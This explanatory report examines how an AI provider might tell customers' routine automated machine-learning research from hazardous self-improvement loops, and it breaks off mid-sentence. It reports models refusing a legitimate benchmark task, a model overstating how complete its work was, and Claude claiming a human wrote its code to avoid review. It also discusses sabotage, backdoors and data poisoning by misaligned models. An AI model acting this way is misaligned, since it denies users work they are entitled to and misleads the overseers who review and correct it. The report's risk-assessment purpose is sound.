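# Telling ordinary automated machine-learning research from hazardous self-improvement loops among an AI provider's customers

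## What the provider is trying to tell apart

A provider is a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that runs large AI models on its own computers and sells access to them. Its customers may be single programmers or large organizations. They reach the models through an app, a coding tool or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the models.

Many customers use these models for machine learning, which means building other programs that learn from data. Much of this is everyday engineering on small models. A few customers could use the same hosted models in a riskier way, running a loop in which an AI system improves itself, the improved version carries out the next round, and people check little of what happens. If such a loop worked well enough, it could produce AI far more capable than its owner could supervise, and the provider's models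 would have done part of the work. The provider has to determine whether it can recognize those customers from the information it receives, without obstructing everyone else.

### How customers automate machine learning

AutoML (automated machine learning) is software that searches for a good model design, settings or data processing for a given task. Older AutoML systems choose from a menu of prewritten components. Newer ones ask a language model to write the candidates as code. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2026) describes LACE, a system of the newer kind for data in tables. The language model first writes four programs, each of which prepares the data and fits a predictor. The researchers' computers run the programs, score them on data held back from training, and return the scores or error messages. The model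 then writes twelve variations, and the system keeps the best four of the old and new programs. The cycle repeats until the model has written 100 programs.

On 68 standard classification tasks, LACE with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini beat two established AutoML systems, auto-sklearn and H2O, and showed no detectable difference from a third, AutoGluon. The program LACE produces sorts table rows into categories and cannot write code, so it cannot write a better version of LACE.

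Some AutoML tools need no human between start and finish. *MLZero* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon system that takes a folder of raw data and returns a trained model. Its agents inspect the files, pick a software library, write code, run it and fix the errors until the code works. Running without a human is the system's appeal, so a provider cannot treat it as a warning sign in itself.

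In agentic coding, a model drafts code, tests it and revises it in a loop. The model's scaffold, or harness, is the code that calls it repeatedly and gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model and scaffold together make an agent. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models and datasets, wrote a plugin for coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) describes a typical job. A customer types one sentence asking the agent to fine-tune a small open model, that is, train it further on a chosen dataset. The agent checks the dataset, picks a cheap processor, estimates that the job will take 20 minutes and cost 30 cents, and asks for approval before submitting it. Anthropic's page for the plugin, *Hugging Face Skills*, lists 34,575 installs.

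Research automation goes further by using AI agents to propose, run and interpret experiments. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the best-known small example. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, gave a coding agent 630 lines of code that train a small language model and left it alone for two days. According to the project's notes (Karpathy, 2026), the agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Applied to a somewhat larger model, those changes sped up training by 11%. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, tried the tool on company data overnight and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments.

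Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML. He answered that older methods were far weaker because they could not write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments or use the internet. The boundary between AutoML and research automation is blurry, and one customer may cross it several times in a week.

### How a self-improvement loop works

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a cycle in which a system proposes a change to itself, evaluates it, keeps it if it succeeds, and then takes part in the next cycle in its modified form. A coding agent could go through this cycle if its owner wanted it to fix software bugs more reliably.

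1. The agent reads the code of its own scaffold and proposes a change, such as a rule that it must reproduce a bug before it tries to fix it.
2. The owner's computer starts a copy of the agent with that change and gives it a set of bugs.
3. A test suite counts how many bugs the copy fixed.
4. If the copy did better than the original, it takes the original's place. If not, the owner's software discards it.
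5. The copy, now slightly better at software work, proposes the next change.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* defines self-improvement by whether a kept change alters how the next improvement comes about. The changes kept in Karpathy's experiment did not meet this test. The small model trained faster after 700 experiments, but the same agent, running on the same underlying model, would have proposed experiment 701. Kahn likewise considers the experiment close to self-improvement but not quite an example of it, because the agent was adjusting a different and much less sophisticated model.

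Some cases fall between a single correction and a full loop. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) separates local improvement, where an agent corrects its work but does not retain what it learned, from persistent adaptation, where it carries what it learned into later sessions. The paper uses the term "recursive development" only for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or accept future changes.

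A self-improvement loop can leave the model's weights, the numbers that training sets inside a neural network, unchanged. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) counts a rewritten scaffold as a legitimate target if it materially changes how the model works in practice. This matters to a provider because a customer can rewrite everything around a hosted model without changing the model. How far such rewriting can go is unsettled. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), self-revision levels off when the set of changes the agent can make stays fixed, and can keep accelerating only if that set grows. The paper hypothesizes that a new scaffold can enlarge the set. Current coding agents do level off, but so did human programmers before AI tools, so the cause cannot be determined from the data.

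*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a self-improvement loop can run through agents, people, automated tests and computers together, rather than through one AI rewriting itself, as long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. For instance, a customer's agent might train a separate model that later takes over the agent's job. The paper also cautions that more AI participation in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of this kind.

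Oversight varies independently of all this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts loops by how each improvement is validated: by a person who reviews every change, by an automatic score with a person auditing the outcome, or by nobody outside the system. It calls a loop bounded if it improves against a fixed external test, and open-ended if it can also change the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers surveyed describe bounded loops with some human audit. The survey reflects published research, however, and notes that it can cover work inside the leading laboratories only where they choose to publish it.

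A hazardous loop is a self-improvement loop that could produce much more capable AI without adequate human oversight or safeguards, so a provider that finds a loop must still judge whether it is hazardous. The bug-fixing agent, for example, completes the whole cycle but is probably harmless, at least while its owner keeps the test suite fixed and reads the changes.

AI laboratories also run research loops of their own, which are separate from their customers' loops. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. The company says it has not reached that point, but Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, while people still chose most of the research directions. OpenAI has also published an account of its research acceleration. A laboratory can assess its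 internal work by reading its code, questioning its staff and counting its processors, but it has no such access to a customer.

### Why the two look alike

The code for ordinary automated research and for a hazardous self-improvement loop can be nearly the same. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Anthropic calls this a miniature version of an experimental research loop and uses it to track how well its models could contribute to AI research. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Karpathy's weekend-sized project gave its agent a closely related task. The files for both contain a training script, a measurement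 and an instruction to improve the result.

The terms researchers use do little to separate ordinary research from hazardous loops. *TabFM-Auto* (2026) describes "self-evolving pipelines", but the system keeps its model frozen and searches only for better ways to prepare tables of data. *AgentX* (2026) describes the "self-iteration" of recommender systems, the software that decides which products or videos to show people. The strongest term is "recursive self-improvement", and *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that software researchers now apply it to loops that improve something outside the model, such as prompts or tools. One of its examples, AIDE², has an outer agent that rewrites the scaffold of an inner research agent, which is much nearer to the provider's concern than a tool for preparing tables. Chen and colleagues complain that the many "self-" labels hide large differences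 in ambition and risk. Karpathy's notes give instructions for training a small model on a single processor, but they open with a joke about a future code base that has become a self-modifying program beyond human comprehension. A filter for alarming words would flag that joke and could miss a customer who wrote plainly about "optimizing the training script".

LACE and the bug-fixing agent also follow the same cycle. Each proposes programs, runs them, scores them and keeps the best. LACE uses a surviving program as material for the next one, whereas in a self-improvement loop the surviving program writes the next version itself. A single proposal or score may not show this difference, because it depends on what the customer does with the result.

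### What passes between customer and provider

In one API call, the customer's software sends the provider text containing instructions, a list of tools the model may ask for, and the user's message. The provider runs the model on that text and sends back the output, which is either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command and report what it prints. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains this procedure for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

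According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request, the customer's program usually carries it out, and the next API call returns the result. The model receives a description of the tool and the tool's output, but never the customer's code behind it. Anthropic runs some tools on its own servers, including web search and a sandbox for executing code, but most tool traffic goes to the customer's own software.

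A long agent session repeats this exchange many times, and the agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes one assignment. SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of 665,453 model calls from Claude and Codex, defines a session as one continuous trace of work, often spanning several problems. Codex resends the earlier messages and tool results with every new call, so a late call can contain much of the session. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute. Bolin adds that Codex keeps each call self-contained partly to serve customers with "zero data retention", whose data OpenAI does not store. The provider therefore has no archive of those customers' earlier calls to reread when a later one raises doubts.

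Training usually happens outside the provider's systems. In the fine-tuning example, Anthropic's computers receive the customer's sentence, produce a training script and a command to submit it, and later receive a job number and some lines of log. The training runs on processors that the customer rents from Hugging Face. LACE trains its candidates on the researchers' own cluster, and its provider learns even less. Kitharidis and colleagues followed good scientific practice by withholding the dataset's name, the column names and the measure of success, so that the language model would not recognize a familiar benchmark. The model received only the type of task, the rough number of rows and a count of columns by kind. A provider could not tell from those prompts whether the table held medical records or flower measurements.

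LACE also builds each new prompt from one earlier program, its score and a summary of the rest, so only the customer has the full record of the search. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes the general problem. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, its own product, but it had no reliable way to link independent requests made through the public API, so it analysed 998,481 tool calls one at a time. Among the most autonomous uses, it found agents that submitted machine-learning models to data science competitions, which is harmless but looks, in a single call, much like any other research automation. Anthropic also could not determine whether some actions were real or simulated. Nor could it tell whether a person reviewed an agent's work after it left the API, so a customer may oversee its agents very well without the provider being able to see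 it.

### Classifiers and their errors

No staff could read all of this traffic, so providers use classifiers, which are separate models that label a request or an account as belonging to a restricted category or not. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier flags a request, the customer receives a refusal that names the category and can have the same request sent to another model, a step known as fallback. One category, "frontier_llm", belongs to a safeguard that Anthropic introduced with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It covers help with developing competing AI models rather than hazardous loops, so it would include a careful competitor but might miss a reckless customer who only rewrites an agent's scaffold. Anthropic warns that benign machine-learning work can also trigger it.

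A false positive is a legitimate request or customer that the provider flags as hazardous. Sensitivity is the share of truly hazardous cases that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly hazardous. The base rate is the share of all customers or requests that are hazardous, whether or not the classifier flags them. When the base rate is low, a classifier can have perfect sensitivity and poor precision. For example, a smoke alarm may detect every fire, but if people in the building make toast every morning and a fire breaks out once in a generation, burnt toast may cause almost all of its alarms.

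## What automated research loops have achieved so far

How many false positives a provider should tolerate depends partly on how much harm a missed loop could do. Published loops give some idea of that harm, since a customer could build most of them on a hosted model. Tests of models' research ability and Anthropic's measurements of its own research also help, although Anthropic has far more staff and processors than almost any customer.

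### Loops that rewrite a scaffold

The Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. According to *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), systems built on language models use tests instead, with an agent editing its own scaffold and keeping whichever version scores higher.

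*Darwin Godel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes the best-known system of this kind, which changes a coding agent's scaffold but not the underlying model. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones, has it modify its own code, and tests the result on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. New agents that can still edit code join the archive, so a weak agent may be the ancestor of a strong one. Over a run, the share of bugs fixed by the best agent rose from 20% to 50%.

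The researchers also ran the system with parts removed. When one fixed agent wrote all the modifications, so that the agent doing the improving never got better, progress did not continue. This is direct evidence that a self-improvement loop can achieve something that ordinary automated search does not, at least on this benchmark. When they removed the archive and always modified the newest agent, the system made very little progress, so a customer who simply leaves an agent to rewrite itself overnight will probably see little improvement.

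Later systems use more sophisticated search methods. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by how productive all its descendants are, and Live-SWE-agent rewrites its own tools while working on a bug.

All these systems try to get more out of a model that does not change. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* shows that a frozen model guarantees an eventual ceiling, even if progress toward it is uneven. More agents do not raise that ceiling. A customer who runs many agents and keeps the best one is still limited to that agent's ceiling. Voting could help only if the agents failed on different tasks, but agents built on one family of models tend to fail together. In the paper's test, the majority got 23 of 55 tasks wrong.

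Several studies cited in *ParetoRSI-Gym* also found that a scaffold tuned on one set of tasks keeps only part of its advantage on unseen tasks. An agent that has more than doubled its bug-fixing score has therefore not doubled its ability to do AI research. The customer can restart the loop with a stronger model, but most of the new capability then comes from the provider's new model rather than the loop.

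### Loops that train a model

A customer can get past the frozen model's limits by training their own model, usually an open one. Karpathy's experiment was a modest example, because the agent had one number to improve and no way to assess whether it was the right one.

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a more ambitious loop for post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In each round the system adds training data, trains the model and tests it again. A memory of confirmed findings and failed attempts keeps the agent from proposing the same mistake twice. The software divides each improvement by the amount of data added and smooths the result. If the smoothed value stays below a set threshold for several rounds in a row, the software registers a plateau.

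Most loops would stop at a plateau. This system changes the test instead, because a plateau can mean either that the model has no more to gain or that the test no longer detects what is wrong with it. The system first diagnoses the errors in more detail, then tries harder examples, then related tasks. If the same failures keep happening, it also changes the agent's scaffold.

In Chen and colleagues' terms, this loop is closer to open-ended than Karpathy's because it can change what it measures. But it does so only by moving up a ladder of measures that people set in advance and can read before the loop starts.

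### How well models choose experiments

A loop that trains models depends heavily on the experiments its agent thinks of. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) was designed to measure the ability to think of good experiments, which researchers call taste, separately from the ability to write code. The model under test describes experiments in words and interprets the results, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt is allowed 40 hours on one H100, a processor common in AI work.

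The eight tasks are secret, but the researchers published a similar, unused one. The goal is to choose the best 500 million tokens (word fragments) for training a small language model from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. For comparison, 24 human experts attempted the eight secret tasks with the same coding agent and processor time. At least two experts worked on each task, and the best attempt at each became the standard.

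The main measure is the compute multiplier, where compute means processor time:

compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needed ÷ processor hours the model needed to reach the same score

The multiplier is the time an expert takes to reach a score divided by the time the model takes, so it is 2 if the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

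Opus 4.8 scored about the same (0.80 instead of 0.84) when it did all the work itself, as a customer's agent normally would, and this cost roughly half as much. Splitting the work between two agents therefore does not explain the result.

These numbers are less alarming than they sound because the quality of the final results has grown much more slowly. Measured by a run's result after 40 hours, regardless of the resources it used, the models' advantage has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Models have become much faster at reaching a good result but only gradually better at improving on it, which a hazardous loop would have to keep doing. Recent models do keep finding improvements for longer than older ones: 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs still found an improvement after the thirtieth hour, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

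Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having a model classify 540 of the final entries as tuning a known recipe, combining known components, modifying a component or inventing one. None contained an invention, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts invented nothing either, so this is weaker evidence of a limit on the models than it seems. Of the experts' entries, 72% combined known components, 20% tuned a recipe and 8% modified a component. Forty hours on one processor may not be enough to invent much, or the tasks may not require invention.

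Clear scoring seems to have helped the models. When the researchers hid the scoring method and the data used for checking progress on four tasks, which is closer to real research, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real gain from luck. The strongest humans first measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

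Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks outright, leaving a gap in the results. This is a small example of models refusing legitimate researchers.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, found a similar pattern in Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reprints METR's findings. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than earlier public Claude models at a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimized the model's training for tasks like this. On an open-ended research assignment and a test of conceptual argument, it remained below expert level. METR concluded that the model would noticeably speed up researchers but probably could not automate a frontier project lasting several weeks.

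Choosing what to work on may be harder for models than choosing the next experiment. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave agents the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The agents matched the human communities in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approaches. This method would undervalue a good idea that nobody pursued. Anthropic avoided that problem by asking experienced safety researchers which of two proposals they preferred. But researchers differ in their preferences, and Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the 92 resulting verdicts about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

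### Anthropic's test of a doubled pace

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) raises concerns about AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams, in AI itself or in fields such as weapons and energy. People who controlled such a system might suddenly gain power over others. If the system had dangerous goals of its own, humanity might lose control. Automated AI research could also make every other risk from AI arrive sooner, and Anthropic thought it was the most likely way for AI to transform the world.

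Models cross Anthropic's threshold if they meet either of two conditions. The first is that they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. In practice, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace that it can attribute to AI, so that work that would once have taken the company two years takes one. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes the August Risk Report's wording, a doubling "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates".

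Doubling the pace of research progress takes much more than doubling staff productivity. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Claude Mythos Preview in April, they estimated on average that it made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that it less than doubled the pace of overall progress. METR suspects the staff's estimates were too high. Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI tools, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Writing code is only one step in research, and the other steps still take time.

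Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had found that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The company raised its rating of the risk from automated research to "low", from "very low" in February. It was also less confident in the new rating, because models had outgrown its most concrete tests and it saw early signs of acceleration.

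Models have not yet mastered CoBench, a test built from real faults that Anthropic's engineers had to solve. The model receives the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and must work out what went wrong. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, gives scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5, 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview and 62.8% for an internal system called Model 2. Customers cannot use Model 2, and according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic has no plans to release it.

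Anthropic again found no sustained doubling when it released Fable 5.1 in September. The model scored about as far above the older trend as other recent Claude models had. In daily use, it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and kept trying things that were not working. But outsiders cannot check much of the evidence for Anthropic's finding, because the company withholds many of its measures of acceleration as sensitive. The measures also lag, so the company would have trouble detecting a change that had just begun.

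This is indirect but reassuring evidence for a provider worried about its customers. Anthropic's own researchers have stronger models than any customer and have not doubled their pace with them, so a customer is unlikely to do so first. However, the test measures how fast a supervised laboratory is moving, so it would miss the danger of a customer whose research moves slowly but without supervision.

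### METR's objections

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the February report's reasoning inadequate. It concentrates on the main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher, which was a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Respondents judged whether the model could replace one within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero, so the survey could not support a claim that the risk was very low.

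Five of the 16 participants at first gave a less sceptical answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also worried that staff might feel pressure to revise an answer when a colleague followed up, although it saw no sign of strong pressure here. Participants could see from the survey's title and introduction that the company would use it to rule out a danger, which may also have influenced their answers.

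METR made a more basic objection to Anthropic's reasoning that the risk was low if the model could not fully automate research. It argued that progress might still accelerate enormously if AI carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people kept choosing the direction. Likewise, having a person direct a customer's research loop is not enough to make it safe.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field.

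Anthropic responded mainly through revisions. METR published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, including an accurate account of the missing survey answer. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. Its September assessment treats acceleration separately from full replacement, and draws on CoBench and daily use where the February report relied on the survey. This partly answers METR's main objection, but outsiders still have to take the company's word because it withheld the measures.

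### Whether computing power limits a customer

Researchers disagree about how much a more capable AI can make up for having fewer processors. This matters because a customer can buy access to an excellent model for a few hundred dollars but cannot easily buy a data center.

Some people expect hardware to be the limit, because ideas about AI need testing and tests take processor time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* (2026) reports that Anthropic also expects available compute to set the pace of full self-improvement. Better judgment would not remove the need for experiments, because researchers acquire judgment largely by seeing how experiments turn out. Past progress has also depended on hardware. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (2023) says that the compute going into AI training grows about fourfold a year, and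 that better algorithms contribute a little over half as much to progress as that growth does. On those figures, a loop running on fixed hardware would lack the larger of the two sources of progress.

The argument is strongest when one compares a customer with a laboratory. If the customer has ten processors and the laboratory has ten thousand, the customer would have to choose experiments a thousand times as well to keep up, which is about ten doublings. Even at the rate TasteVal measured, that would take two and a half years, assuming the laboratory didn't get better at choosing experiments in the meantime. The laboratory would probably improve too, since it has the same models or better ones.

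The opposing case starts with loops that need hardly any hardware of the customer's own. A system like the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't train a model, and most of its computation runs on the provider's processors, which the customer pays for by the request. Customers who do want to train a model can start from an open one, since someone else has already paid the largest cost.

Good judgment also lets customers get more research out of the hardware they have. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) describes taste as a multiplier on compute and quotes the *AI 2027* forecast that hardware bottlenecks will cause sharply diminishing returns unless AI gets better at selecting experiments. TasteVal suggests that it is getting better. Models can also spend more time thinking and less time testing. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced Opus 5.0 to keep reasoning between experiments, it began to predict results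 and set conditions for abandoning a run. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% and its total cost by 53%, but the uncertainty range for the efficiency gain included zero.

If such gains grew fast enough, AI research could sustain its own acceleration without new hardware, which some forecasters call a software-only intelligence explosion. Tom Cunningham and colleagues have worked out a condition for self-sustaining progress, and Jaffe and Sherburn combine that condition with their own results. For progress to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that summarizes a model's performance on many benchmarks, must raise effective research effort by about 15%. Based on the productivity gains that companies have reported, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point raises it by only about 9%.

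That estimate leaves out taste. On TasteVal the compute multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points, so each point makes experimental compute go further by

ln 2 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 0.151, or about 15%.

With this effect added, progress sustains itself if the return to better researchers, which measures how strongly progress responds to their quality, is above about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at between 0.15 and 0.3, so the condition holds for most of the range. But that result assumes a laboratory with no human researchers. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, the condition fails in the lower half of the range, and it fails across the whole range once more than about 30% of spending goes to experiments.

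Jaffe and Sherburn rightly call these calculations naive extrapolations, because they depend on a trend observed on one processor, with quick and reliable scoring, also holding for huge training runs. A customer's unattended loop meets the requirement of having no human researchers, but the agent would have to replace those researchers completely, and METR's tests suggest that it cannot yet do so.

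Most customers are probably limited by either the hosted model's capability or their own supply of processors. A loop that only rewrites a scaffold needs little compute but is limited by the hosted model, while a loop that trains models can get past that limit but needs more processors the further it goes. Customers who combine a strong hosted model with a large cluster of their own could do the most harm. There are probably few of them, and the provider can't see their clusters.

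## Where to draw the line

The definition of a hazardous loop leaves several judgments to the reviewer. One reviewer may accept a weekly glance at the results as adequate oversight, while another may want a person to read every change. To get consistent decisions, a provider has to specify what each term requires. It first has to decide which harm it is trying to prevent, because discussions of customers' AI research often conflate three different harms.

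### Three different harms

One risk is that the provider speeds up another developer that has weaker safeguards. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic worried about helping others build systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". In June, in the system card (the safety document) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic gave this concern as the reason for its safeguard on frontier LLM development. The risk comes from customers with enough staff and processors to train a leading model, even if they don't run a self-improvement loop. Their engineers could write all the code themselves and ask the hosted model only for advice.

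People dispute this harm more than the other two. Anthropic says it is not obvious whether faster AI development makes the world more or less safe overall. Faster progress leaves researchers less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, and governments less time to regulate. But it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and bring powerful AI before hardware is plentiful enough to allow even faster progress. Which customers are a concern depends on which of these arguments matters most. If it is the loss of time, every frontier developer is a concern, including Anthropic, but if it is the democracies' lead, a developer's country may matter more than its safety practices.

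Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, proposes restricting the leader instead. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would stop using it for frontier research while everyone else kept access, so that the frontier does not advance (quoted in Fortune, 2026). This might slow the leader, but it would help everyone behind it catch up, including developers with poor safeguards. It would also require each new leader to stop in turn.

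Anthropic acts as if the concern is real. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company guarding its trade secrets would have done the same, so the redactions do not show how much of the motive was safety.

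A customer may start a loop that it cannot control. In the February report, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how likely automated research was to end in a catastrophe such as humanity losing control, but they thought effects on this scale were at least plausible once AI could automate nearly everything people do to advance research. The concern here is a customer whose loop improves quickly while people check little of it. That customer may be a small startup with good intentions and no plan to compete with any AI laboratory.

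The hosted model may quietly undermine a customer's AI research. Anthropic's risk reports list eight pathways by which a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could contribute to a catastrophe. Pathway 7 is sabotage of research at other developers with the resources to train frontier systems. Anthropic considers whether a model might do deliberately poor safety research, hide backdoors in code or poison the training data of later models inside Anthropic itself, and Pathway 7 covers similar acts at a customer's company. The customer is the victim in this case, and a careful laboratory that gives the model important work is as exposed as a careless one.

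Anthropic thinks such sabotage is unlikely because it has found no consistent goals in its models that would lead to it. In automated tests, the models tended to view Anthropic more favorably than other frontier developers, but not to the point of undermining them. In a less reassuring test, outside testers started Claude Mythos 5 partway through tasks in which the earlier steps already aimed to compromise research, and it carried on more often than previous models had. Anthropic discounts this result because the model had not chosen those earlier steps.

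Anthropic has become less confident in monitoring as a protection against pathway 7. In February it rated monitoring as moderate and its contractual ban on building competing models as weak. By June it had swapped the two ratings, partly because the new safeguard gave rival developers less reason to use Fable 5 for AI research. In its August report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from customers' use of a misaligned model was less likely than harm from its own use. Axios reports that the company nevertheless raised its general estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

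These harms involve different customers. A careful rival could be sabotaged without endangering anyone, while a startup that isn't a rival could lose control of a loop. A rule against helping competitors would therefore restrict the careful rival but not the startup.

### Five criteria

The five criteria below are a synthesis of published sources, not any provider's policy. Each has four grades, and a higher grade means more cause for concern.

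| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer is improving | Settings or data preparation | An agent's scaffold | A small or specialized model | A model near the frontier |
| Who runs the next round | People | Fixed software or a fixed agent that builds on earlier results | The improved system does part of the work | The improved system proposes and makes the next changes |
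| Computing over three months | A few processors | Up to about 100 processors | More than 100 processors, but under 5% of a leading model's training compute | 5% or more of a leading model's training compute |
| Human review | An expert reads every change before it takes effect | An expert examines each round | A person sees only scores or the final result | Nobody looks |
| Safeguards on the product | The product is too limited to need special ones | The customer has evidence that they match the product's abilities | The customer has plans or partial evidence | The customer has none |

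Grades are better than a yes-or-no test because even experts with unusual access cannot always tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) also advised Anthropic to give staff more finely graded answer options when they assessed a model.

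**What the customer is improving.** Targets are ranked by how far an improvement could go, so a scaffold built on an unchanged model ranks below a model in training. Anthropic's June examples of frontier LLM development were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for distributing training over many processors, and the design of AI chips. All three are tools, so a reviewer also has to ask what model the customer wants to build with them.

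The criterion of **who runs the next round** comes from the definition of self-improvement in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*. LACE, which searches for programs to classify tables, would score 1, and the Darwin Gödel Machine would score 3. Anthropic looks for something similar in its own research, because if acceleration compounds, each new model should be further above the older trend than the last.

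**Computing.** Anthropic treats its February risk assessment as open to doubt if a new model shows gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute. It exempts updates that take less than 5% of the compute used to fine-tune the earlier model, if there is good reason to expect no important change in behavior. Both figures are ratios, so they stay useful as training runs grow. The table uses the 5% figure for a different purpose. Its limit of 100 processors is arbitrary, but reviewers need some number to agree. Reviewers should also count the provider's processors, since a loop that rewrites a scaffold does most of its computing there. Counting over three months makes it harder for a customer to split one large project into several small ones.

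**Human review.** In its February report, Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely when people inside a powerful organization heavily review and rework what AI models produce, but highly plausible when models routinely do major technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees might. Chen and colleagues sort research loops in a similar way.

People can approve a change without reviewing it. When Anthropic's coding tool asks employees to approve a command, their checks appear weak against even simple attempts to make the command look relevant. The company thinks this is because the checks almost never turn up anything malicious. Most users also let the tool change code without asking. A customer cannot rely on the agent's own account either, since the June system card describes a case where Claude tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review.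 The table therefore requires an expert to examine the work closely enough to notice serious problems.

**Safeguards on the product.** This criterion comes from Anthropic's concern about "commensurate safeguards". The company recommends that developers of highly capable systems make a strong argument that those systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. The evidence could include tests of a model's ability and tendency to deceive, limits on its access, and monitoring of its actions. Such an argument would earn a 1. Reviewers will often have to grade a plan, because the product does not exist yet.

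Reviewers should not add the grades together, since a customer with a large cluster and careful staff could get the same total as one with a small cluster and no supervision. A better rule follows the definition of a hazardous loop and requires all of these conditions:

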